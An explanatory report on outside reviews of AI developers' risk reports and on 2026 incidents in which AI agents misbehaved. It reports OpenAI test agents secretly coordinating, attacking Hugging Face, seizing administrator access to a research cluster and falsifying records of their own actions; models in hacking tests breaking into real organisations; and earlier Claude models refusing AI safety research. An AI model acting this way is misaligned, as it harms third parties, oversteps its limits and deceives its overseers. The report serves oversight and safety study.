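METR then reviewed the revised report separately and published both reviews on 12 March. In the second review, it dropped two significant and six minor issues. For example, Anthropic had assumed in the first version that dangerous aims would mainly arise in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and METR had objected that they could also arise in other stages. METR dropped this objection in the second review and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous aims.

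METR remained "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such aims from Anthropic's tests. It also made a smaller request, that the new report repeat a condition from the 2025 pilot. Anthropic's conclusion in the pilot had depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at a large scale, since that company might have weaker safeguards. Anthropic's revision did not satisfy METR on this point. Stating the condition would have taken Anthropic very little effort, so this omission is harder to explain than a refusal to run an expensive experiment.

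METR (2026) recommends that people read its first review because that review covers Anthropic's original report. This is sensible because, although a developer should get credit for improving its report, people also need to know how good the company's reasoning was before an outsider corrected it.

### The staff survey

METR's next review, published in May 2026, was more critical. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Its older tests had become too easy to show the limits of the models' abilities, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

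Anthropic supplied the survey questions, some results of its internal monitoring for faster research, and summaries of its follow-up conversations with staff for METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The system card for Opus 4.6 had disclosed that, of the 16 respondents, three at first thought the replacement likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted only these five and then counted them all as negative. METR found from Anthropic's private explanation that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

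The lowest answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%. Sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have ticked the same box as sixteen who saw no chance. So the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low, even if everyone answered accurately. METR also thought that the title and wording might encourage staff to understate the model's abilities, and it doubted that people can judge well how much AI affects their own work.

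METR also objected to Anthropic's argument itself, because AI progress could speed up dramatically even if people still did part of the research. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only choose the research direction. Anthropic's argument addressed only full automation, so it did not rule out this case.

METR found that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use had produced no sign that the model could automate research in a key field.

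Anthropic's response was modest. METR updated its review to account for changes Anthropic had yet to publish, including a correct description of the missing survey answer. The updated review listed one fewer significant issue and one fewer minor issue, but METR still judged the evidence inadequate. Correcting the count made Anthropic's report more honest, but the survey was still too coarse to support Anthropic's conclusion.

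The first three Anthropic reviews allow a rough comparison of how many complaints METR withdrew:

| Review | Significant issues before and after revision | Minor issues before and after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 |
| Automated R&D section, May 2026 | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 |

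METR marked none of these issues as critical, the label it uses when it significantly disagrees with the main conclusion. The share of significant issues that disappeared fell from half to a fifth, but this does not show that Anthropic became less willing to listen. Some of the pilot's final issues were new, and the last row includes changes that METR only expected. Some issues also required more work than others. Replacing a survey with a good test of a model's limits may take months, for example, while rewriting a vague claim takes an afternoon.

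### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered released models and some unreleased ones. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before because its best tests had become too easy. METR reviewed these two parts separately, with very different access for each review.

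Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. SecureBio does not give developers a veto over unfavourable results. The review appeared on 20 October, more than two months after the report, so people who read the report in August did not have the review.

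The review of 5 November drew on much more information. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive internal data for an 11-week investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is only useful if it comes before the danger is high.

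The dispute had moved to the acceleration that METR had accused Anthropic of neglecting in May. Anthropic held in August that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported. METR found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

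These figures do not prove that Anthropic was wrong in August, because METR was describing the situation in October, after Anthropic had trained further models, and because faster progress on benchmarks is not the same as faster research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the official review, writing in a comment that it looked to her as if the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

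Outsiders will find it hard to settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the risk. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, including the unwelcome one about the threshold, but few people can check how it reached them.

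### Changes after government testing

Developers and government institutes have also described improvements that followed joint tests, such as fixes for the safety problems that Brundage and colleagues mention. These are the parties' own accounts, and they do not always establish that the testing caused the change.

Earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic wrote in its report on Opus 4.6 that these refusals had been especially common in UK AISI's tests and that the new model had improved significantly. METR objected that Anthropic had not analysed the cause of the improvement, then withdrew the objection after a private explanation. METR knows more than the public about why the refusals declined. Anthropic may have changed its training because of what UK AISI found, or there may be another reason.

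### Why a review cannot replace a test

In all these cases the developer built the argument and METR commented on it. This arrangement helps because the developer knows its own systems best, and because writing out a case forces it to make definite claims that others can challenge. Anthropic's mistake about training pressure came to light because Anthropic had given a specific answer that METR could question.

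However, the developer also decides what the analysis covers. For gpt-oss, OpenAI defined the attacker as someone with limited resources. It did not ask METR what would happen if, for example, a biology company retrained the model at great expense and then released its own version for others to modify, or whether OpenAI's danger thresholds were right. A reviewer could approve every step of such an analysis and still leave more important questions unanswered.

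It is also hard to tell what a withdrawn objection shows, because the developer may have satisfied the reviewer by running a better experiment, explaining something in private or making a weaker claim. All three are legitimate, but only a better experiment gives the public new evidence about the model. METR reduces this ambiguity by marking issues it resolved through private correspondence and listing those it dropped after a revision.

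The most serious limitation applies to models that nobody outside the company has used. METR's March and May reviews of the evidence on Opus 4.6 both gave weight to the fact that the public had used the model for weeks or months without a major incident. An unreleased model has no such record, and the August report covered at least one such model. Reviewers of such a model must either trust the developer's evidence or ask for the kind of access that METR received in the autumn of 2026.

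### How many requests received a public answer

These cases can be compared by the share of the reviewer's requests that the developer answered publicly, whether or not it agreed. This share can be calculated from the documents for only two of the cases.

METR made 17 recommendations for gpt-oss and published OpenAI's response to each of the six high-urgency ones, or 35% of the total. The share with a published response may be higher, because OpenAI's own list mixes METR's recommendations with those of other reviewers. OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of METR's recommendations and published three refusals, so the share is at most 12 of 17, or 71%.

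In the pilot sabotage review, Anthropic responded to all five of METR's requests for further detail. The public learned the substance of two answers, about training pressure and internal reports of violations. For the other three, METR confirmed that it had received information but did not publish it. For Opus 4.6, METR says only that it asked about more than two dozen points. It does not list them, so we can't calculate what share of the answers became public.

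These percentages are too uncertain to rank the companies, and the requests differed in kind. METR asked OpenAI to change an experiment and asked Anthropic mainly for information. The measure also weights every request equally, so adding a plot counts as much as publishing the threshold at which a model is judged too dangerous to release without further safeguards.

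## What did OpenAI grant and refuse in the Hugging Face investigation?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. They broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the attack the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

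OpenAI then let outsiders examine what its agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the same day OpenAI published its own report. METR's report includes a dated account of its main requests and OpenAI's answers, so readers can follow the negotiation more closely than they usually can with a pre-release test.

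### The terms agreed on 29 July

METR and OpenAI reached their agreement on 29 July. OpenAI (2026) announced the assessment that day and said the investigators would publish its terms and scope. A letter published by ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, called for a thorough investigation supported by independent auditors. The letter is dated 30 July, so OpenAI cannot have been responding to it, though it may well have expected such demands.

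OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the service OpenAI's agents use to install software, on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. METR's evidence supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. Almost all the records METR saw were from 7 July or later. This may be why *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, while *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Redwood Research, 2026), the web edition of the same report, lists the longer period at the top.

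The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the behaviour?

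OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym, a benchmark that other researchers had built. The answer was useful, though a sceptic might suspect OpenAI of wanting to shift some of the blame to the benchmark. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the benchmark's target programs are impossible to break into by the permitted route, and METR found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. This does not excuse OpenAI, which chose to run the benchmark and was responsible for containing the agents.

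Everything else was out of scope, so METR could not investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The dates set for METR's investigation excluded other events that OpenAI itself described. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages during training since May, and that between 13 and 19 July they worked their way to full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

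The questions also did not cover what OpenAI's staff did during the chosen period. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but METR had no mandate to ask why the staff gave that advice.

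The scope may have been narrow partly because OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to help it check what the agents had done inside its network and others'. Using specialists for this is sensible, but advising a company on its findings is different from publishing independent findings.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the investigation in general. Beyond that, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Most of the evidence was non-public, so OpenAI could have removed nearly any detail.

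### Two days become six

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and they could use more data each time.

| | 29 to 31 July | 5 and 6 August | 15 and 16 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts (records of one agent's reasoning and actions) | About 80, then about 285 | About 285 | About 1,300 |
| Entries from the agents' main message board | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
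| Usage limit for OpenAI's models, in tokens per minute | 40 million | 180 million | 400 million |
| State of the findings | No confident conclusions | Clearer picture of the agents' reasoning, but major gaps in the data | Nearly complete record of activity on the main board |

During the first visit, METR asked for broader data so it could form its own picture of the incident. OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries from the message board, though the entries arrived late on the last day. In the draft it submitted on 1 August, METR wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions, partly because it did not know how complete the data were. OpenAI sent comments the next day and offered a second visit.

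On 3 August, METR described a larger set of data that would make it more confident that it had seen all the relevant activity. It also offered to continue with the data it had, as long as it could state the gaps clearly. OpenAI chose the second option and said it would need substantial extra time to reconstruct everything METR had described. Calling this a refusal would be a little unfair, since METR itself had proposed the alternative.

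At the next visit, METR learned that OpenAI had assembled the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Data chosen this way can mislead, even unintentionally, because the search can miss what the searcher doesn't know to look for. METR therefore took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of them. With so few messages, the true share of attack messages that METR could trace might be anywhere from about 4% to 48% (a 95% confidence interval), but even 48% would mean that METR lacked most of the relevant activity.

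After a test based on 15 messages, OpenAI repeated it with about 300 and concluded that METR's transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. On 12 August, it invited the METR team back to study a fuller set. The next day, METR sent a new list of the data it would need. OpenAI replied on 14 August that it could supply most of it, and METR had the transcripts on 15 August.

The new set contained 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. OpenAI had selected them with a simple search for any agent that used the main message board, so the selection no longer depended on anyone's theory of the attack. METR repeated its test with 100 new messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them. It estimated that it now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The set was narrower than the one METR had described on 3 August, which fits OpenAI's claim that the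 full request would have taken too long, but also suggests that the two sides could have agreed on a workable compromise 12 days earlier.

Some requests were easier to meet. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. OpenAI raised METR's usage limit tenfold over the three visits. OpenAI's cyber filters at first interfered with this analysis, so the company gave METR a version of the model without them.

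METR also asked to speak to researchers investigating the incident and interviewed nine of them in some depth. One pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated messages from other agents as instructions. METR could not pursue this lead because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope.

### What the extra data changed

After the second visit, METR understood the agents' reasoning about ethics better but still could not tell how sophisticated their coordination was. With the fuller set of transcripts, it could see which agents had written and read particular messages, sort the messages by project, and put the large joint projects in order. It also corrected some mistakes. For instance, METR had thought one recurring name referred to a phase of a project, but it belonged to one of the agents organising the work.

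METR's most important discovery on the third visit was that agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials, though it could not rule out subtler ones. An earlier search for deception had missed these cases, so the extra time probably mattered as well as the extra data. If METR had published after the planned two days, its report would have covered less than a third of the activity and would probably have treated the falsified records as accurate.

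Some of the final conclusions still depend on the earlier, smaller samples because METR did not have time to repeat every analysis. For example, it checked only 10 to 30 transcripts to see whether agents understood that they were doing something unintended. It found many clear examples, but such a small sample gives only a rough idea of how common this awareness was.

### What OpenAI did not provide

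About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model, which METR could not run. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. On 28 July, a day before the agreement with METR, OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted research access to it. This is a reasonable precaution with a model that has just broken into another company.

The restriction still severely limited what METR could learn. METR could read what the agents had done, but it could not change the conditions, for example by giving the agents a way to report that a task was impossible, and see whether they behaved differently. OpenAI ran some experiments of its own after the incident. It built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with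 the instructions and software used for ChatGPT, but it does not say which model it tested. The result is relevant to whether ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack, a question METR had agreed not to assess.

METR also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset. METR gives no reason for this rule, but OpenAI may have wanted to protect trade secrets or keep visitors out of systems it was still repairing. METR needed OpenAI's help for one useful check. It worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine about 18.8 million further entries that were not in its own copy of the message board, and confirmed that they did not look like intentional messages.

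The transcripts included approximate times for the start and end of each agent's run, but not for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct the times of individual actions with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see the real time. It then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions and found that its estimates were right to within a few minutes. In a larger test of about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, although the worst was about nine hours. OpenAI's refusal therefore meant extra work for METR and left the order of a few events in doubt, but it probably did not affect the main conclusions.

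OpenAI further limited what the public could read, citing intellectual property. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version. METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal research model. The missing context matters more than the missing quotations, because it could help other experts work out why the model behaved as it did.

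OpenAI sent four rounds of comments between 2 and 24 August. In response, METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of its report. METR says in its redaction statement, a public note on the removed material, that OpenAI took out nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions.

### The terms compared with METR's own proposal

The day before the agreement, METR published a proposal for how AI companies should investigate serious incidents of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, allowing a comparison with what OpenAI accepted.

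| What METR proposed | What happened in this investigation |
|---|---|
| Independent researchers lead the investigation or review it in depth | Outsiders led a narrow investigation while OpenAI ran its own |
| Establish which models took part and how their reasoning developed | Yes |
| Check for deception and for collusion between agents | Yes |
| Establish which safeguards were active | METR reported that the cyber filters were off, but could not assess whether they would have stopped the attack |
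| Ask whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances | No, out of scope |
| Trace the behaviour to its causes in training | No, out of scope |
| Judge whether the planned repairs would address those causes | No, out of scope |
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | METR had GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis, but not the main model |
| Study complete transcripts or test environments | Nearly complete transcripts by the third visit |
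| Interview staff | Yes, nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | No |
| Retrain models without parts of the data, to see what changes (ideally) | No |
| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site within a period of two and a half weeks |

OpenAI agreed to most of the questions about what had happened, but to none about why. METR had anticipated something like this in its proposal, saying that narrower initial investigations could give the public basic facts sooner. METR does not report whether it asked for the excluded topics during the talks on 29 July, so outsiders cannot tell which topics OpenAI refused and which METR agreed to leave out for the sake of speed.

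Three people would have struggled to trace the causes of the behaviour in a few weeks, and doing so would have exposed some of OpenAI's most valuable secrets. But the company did have relevant evidence. OpenAI reports that attempts to cheat by probing its systems became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. This explanation is plausible and unflattering to OpenAI. However, METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was out of scope. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word on what caused the behaviour, which is the most important question for preventing another incident.

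### Whether it set a good precedent

METR and Redwood Research said that the exercise set "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations of misaligned AI. They noted that OpenAI had involved outsiders while its own inquiry was still under way, and that its staff had made time for them during an unusually busy period. OpenAI also shared more than a thousand transcripts, which it attested were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction. The investigators could also cite the two extra visits, which OpenAI did not have to offer, as evidence of goodwill.

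Critics replied in online discussions that the investigation was far too small and too narrow. They noted that three people had six days to study one of the most serious AI incidents so far, that they could not run the model behind most of the attack, and that the terms barred them from investigating the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Some also denied that the report was independent, because OpenAI could remove material from it and decline to invite METR next time.

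The two sides hardly disagree about the facts. Almost everything the critics rely on comes from METR's description of the investigation's terms and limitations, which OpenAI had agreed to let METR publish. They disagree about what to compare the investigation with. It was clearly an improvement on having only OpenAI's account but less than the full investigation METR had described in its proposal.

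The critics make a particularly good point about the use of AI for the analysis. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which METR could check only in places. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and in one case described a deceptive act so mildly that METR considered the summary misleading. METR acknowledged that it might not have noticed if the model had lied. It defended the method by saying that people could not have read so much material in the time available. That is surely true, but it is also a reason to have more time and a larger team, or a second opinion from another company's model. METR does not explain whether it could have used another company's model.

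OpenAI's editorial power is harder to assess. The published report contains much that embarrasses OpenAI, including the finding that hundreds of its agents joined an attack that many of them recognised as out of bounds, so it seems too strong to say that OpenAI reduced the report to publicity. But METR concedes that its relationship with AI companies influenced how it handled the drafting, editing and redactions. It worried that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but readers cannot know what the report would have said without this concern.

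Some critics want a law that would create an equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, or at least require AI companies to accept outside investigators after a sufficiently serious incident. Investigators would then no longer need an invitation, so METR would have much less reason to worry about discouraging invitations. While investigations remain voluntary, a developer that dislikes the result of one can offer narrower terms for the next, or refuse it.

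## Who must act when the test itself is unsafe?

OpenAI was running its own test when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Several other incidents that became public that summer happened in environments that outside testers had built, which made it less clear who was responsible for containing the model.

Hacking tests often run with a model's cyber filters off so that the filters don't hide what the model can do. But they also help prevent the model from doing harm during a test. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the safeguards on the company's public models would have blocked the behaviour it found in three such tests. Without those safeguards, safety depended mostly on the test environment.

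Hacking tests also put more strain on the test environment than most tests. They push a model to work around obstacles persistently and creatively, and testers run them many thousands of times, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The cybersecurity tester Irregular ran the environments in most of the 2026 cases. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the incident rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and the runs were independent, 10,000 runs would have a 63% chance of producing at least one incident.

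The developer decides whether to turn off the filters, and whoever runs the environment controls its connection to the internet. A contractor such as Irregular, whose customers are the developers, may also write the scenario and invent the companies the model has to attack. In the tests that Anthropic investigated, Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but Irregular's environment gave it access. Either company could have prevented the incidents by comparing the instructions with the environment.

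### Who noticed, and who told whom

| Models and test | Who ran the environment | Who noticed | Who told whom | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, January to July | Irregular | Anthropic, from 23 July | Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations about three incidents on 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, 25 to 28 July | UK AISI | UK AISI, 28 July | UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August | 4 August |
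| OpenAI's models | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta's model | Irregular | Not public | Irregular says it told all affected developers in late July | 5 August |
| Google's model, May | Irregular | Not public | As for Meta. Google says it made sure the three affected organisations knew | 18 September |

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts of its hacking tests. It found signs of internet access and stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs, each involving a different organisation's real systems. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

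The earliest of these incidents happened in April. The Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This criticism seems fair. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally it only ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the sample, but if it had checked 1% of runs at random, it would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs behind the three incidents.

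Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It found the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to conduct an outside investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

UK AISI's case was different because it had deliberately connected its test to the internet so that the agents could download tools. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons,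 they briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity authority, later that day.

UK AISI responded quickly to the alert, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the test. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. It started the exercise four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests. Anthropic's July account mentions no warning to testers other than Irregular. A call to UK AISI on 24 July might have prevented the exercise or at least changed its settings.

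UK AISI was also slow to communicate, contacting OpenAI six days after containing the incident. During those six days, OpenAI could not use what UK AISI had learned to check whether its model was doing the same thing in other tests.

Meta and Google have said much less. Meta confirmed its case on 5 August. In a statement reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison (2026), its spokesperson attributed the case to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Meta was still investigating at the time, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and refused to tell NPR (2026) more about what its model had done.

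Anthropic described the same kind of fault as a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. It acknowledged that both companies could have checked the connection beforehand and monitored the logs, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Meta did not say in its statement whether it had checked the environment or monitored the test, though it may be right about who made the mistake.

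Google confirmed its three incidents only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it did not need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. Its model had stopped in each case before doing further damage. This is a reason to worry less about the model, but it doesn't make the test environment safer for the next model tested there. Other developers were using the same contractor, and a warning in May might have prevented some of the later incidents. However, Google may have learned of the problem only when Irregular contacted it in late July.

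Irregular published its account in mid-August. It said it had waited until all relevant customers had commented publicly, yet Google did not comment until September. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents. A contractor depends on its customers for work, so it has a reason to let them speak first. But the public then learns about a shared fault only as quickly as each developer chooses to disclose it. Anthropic took seven days from its first signs of trouble, OpenAI took six days from Irregular's notice, and Google took about seven weeks.

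In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. A disclosure rule would probably have made the most difference in Google's case, as long as it covered incidents that the developer believes harmed nobody.

### Anthropic's conditions for starting again

Anthropic resumed its internal hacking tests first. It kept outside hacking tests of unreleased models on hold until it had new conditions in place, and those tests were running again by 31 August. Anthropic doesn't give the exact restart date, but the pause lasted at most 39 days.

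Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. This was a request from a developer to its testers, the reverse of the usual direction. Irregular and UK AISI had already announced changes of their own:

| What Anthropic asks of testers | What Irregular announced | What UK AISI announced |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access by default, with a check before every evaluation | New protocols, and a fresh review of each evaluation before it runs | Finer network controls, and internet access only with an active justification |
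| Have the model try to escape from the environment before the real test | A team to challenge its assumptions about containment | No such step |
| Confirm that the model can solve the task in principle | No such step | Extra checks that each task is solvable by the intended route |
| State in every prompt what the model may and may not do | A clearer process for agreeing on the set-up with customers | Limits set in advance on what a model could do beyond its task |
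| Watch each run live and end it if the model goes out of bounds | Better log monitoring and more manual review | Live monitoring that can flag or block actions |

Some of these practices are demanding. For the escape test, Anthropic wants the tester to have the model analyse the environment's configuration, then tell it to break out, under close human supervision and without internet access. Ideally, the tester would place the whole environment inside a second one, so that a model that escapes the first is still contained. The escape test has to be done at length before the evaluation begins, but Irregular says its evaluations typically have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. A developer that wants these checks will therefore probably have to give its testers more time.

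Testers are supposed to check that tasks are solvable because a model that cannot complete a task as intended tends to look for other ways. In some of UK AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions had made it appear to the agent that no permitted solution existed. For a similar reason, Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody has misconfigured the network, the first sentence is still a clear instruction, but the second is false, and the model may treat whatever it can reach as part of the exercise.

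Anthropic says it follows the same practices itself. It also built a classifier, an automatic filter that detects when a model tries to escape from a test or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and paused some training environments for several weeks. It had been strengthening its security since April, at one point moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It concedes that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones.

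Anthropic checked several of its monitors against the incidents and found that the new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Other monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, missed one incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. This supports Anthropic's request that testers monitor network activity as well as the model's reasoning. But Anthropic ran these checks on its own monitors, and nobody has reported how well testers' monitors perform.

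The default ban on internet access could make some tests less informative. Irregular argues that access is sometimes critical for realism, since real attackers use the internet. Anthropic allows exceptions for unreleased models, but only after working with the tester to determine whether it can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. This gives the developer some influence over the tester's method, which seems justified when strangers could be harmed. But a developer could also use that influence to rule out a test that might make its model look dangerous.

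Meta and Google do not appear to have published comparable conditions. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the company had worked with its partner on changes to the latter's testing processes, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. She did not describe the changes or mention any at Google. OpenAI said it would review its own approach and bring together government institutes, testers and other developers to work on shared practices.

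Better test environments also solve only part of the problem. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. In September, it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed and concluded that they had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. A tester can close a network connection, but only the developer can correct that kind of behaviour in training. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

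### How secure the testers are

Developers also have to consider what a tester could leak or lose. METR published its security measures in February 2026. When a developer gives it an unreleased model, only the researchers working on that evaluation can run the model or see its output, and they keep their analysis code in a copy that other staff cannot open. METR checks new employees' backgrounds, trains them with mock questions designed to make them reveal a secret, and logs slips and near misses.

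METR's staff can access most services only from approved devices, and outside specialists advise METR on security. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an auditor checks whether a company's controls are well designed at one point in time. A Type II report would also cover whether the controls worked over a period of months, so a cautious developer could reasonably ask for one. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026.

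Developers and testers need a way to decide how much security is enough. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) propose one in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops with developers, testers and security specialists in late 2025. Google supported the project, and the framework could affect what access Google has to grant testers.

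Hurel and colleagues start from the complaint that developers restrict access for security reasons while testers lack the information they need. They list seven risks of giving outsiders access:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- manipulation of the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- compromised login details
- access that continues after it should have ended.

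They then rate how severe each risk is for six types of access, which range from sending the model questions to examining its training data or internal workings. For each risk they propose technical, procedural or contractual controls and assign each one to the developer, the tester or both. For example, the two sides can limit a tester's access to what the test requires and set an expiry date for it.

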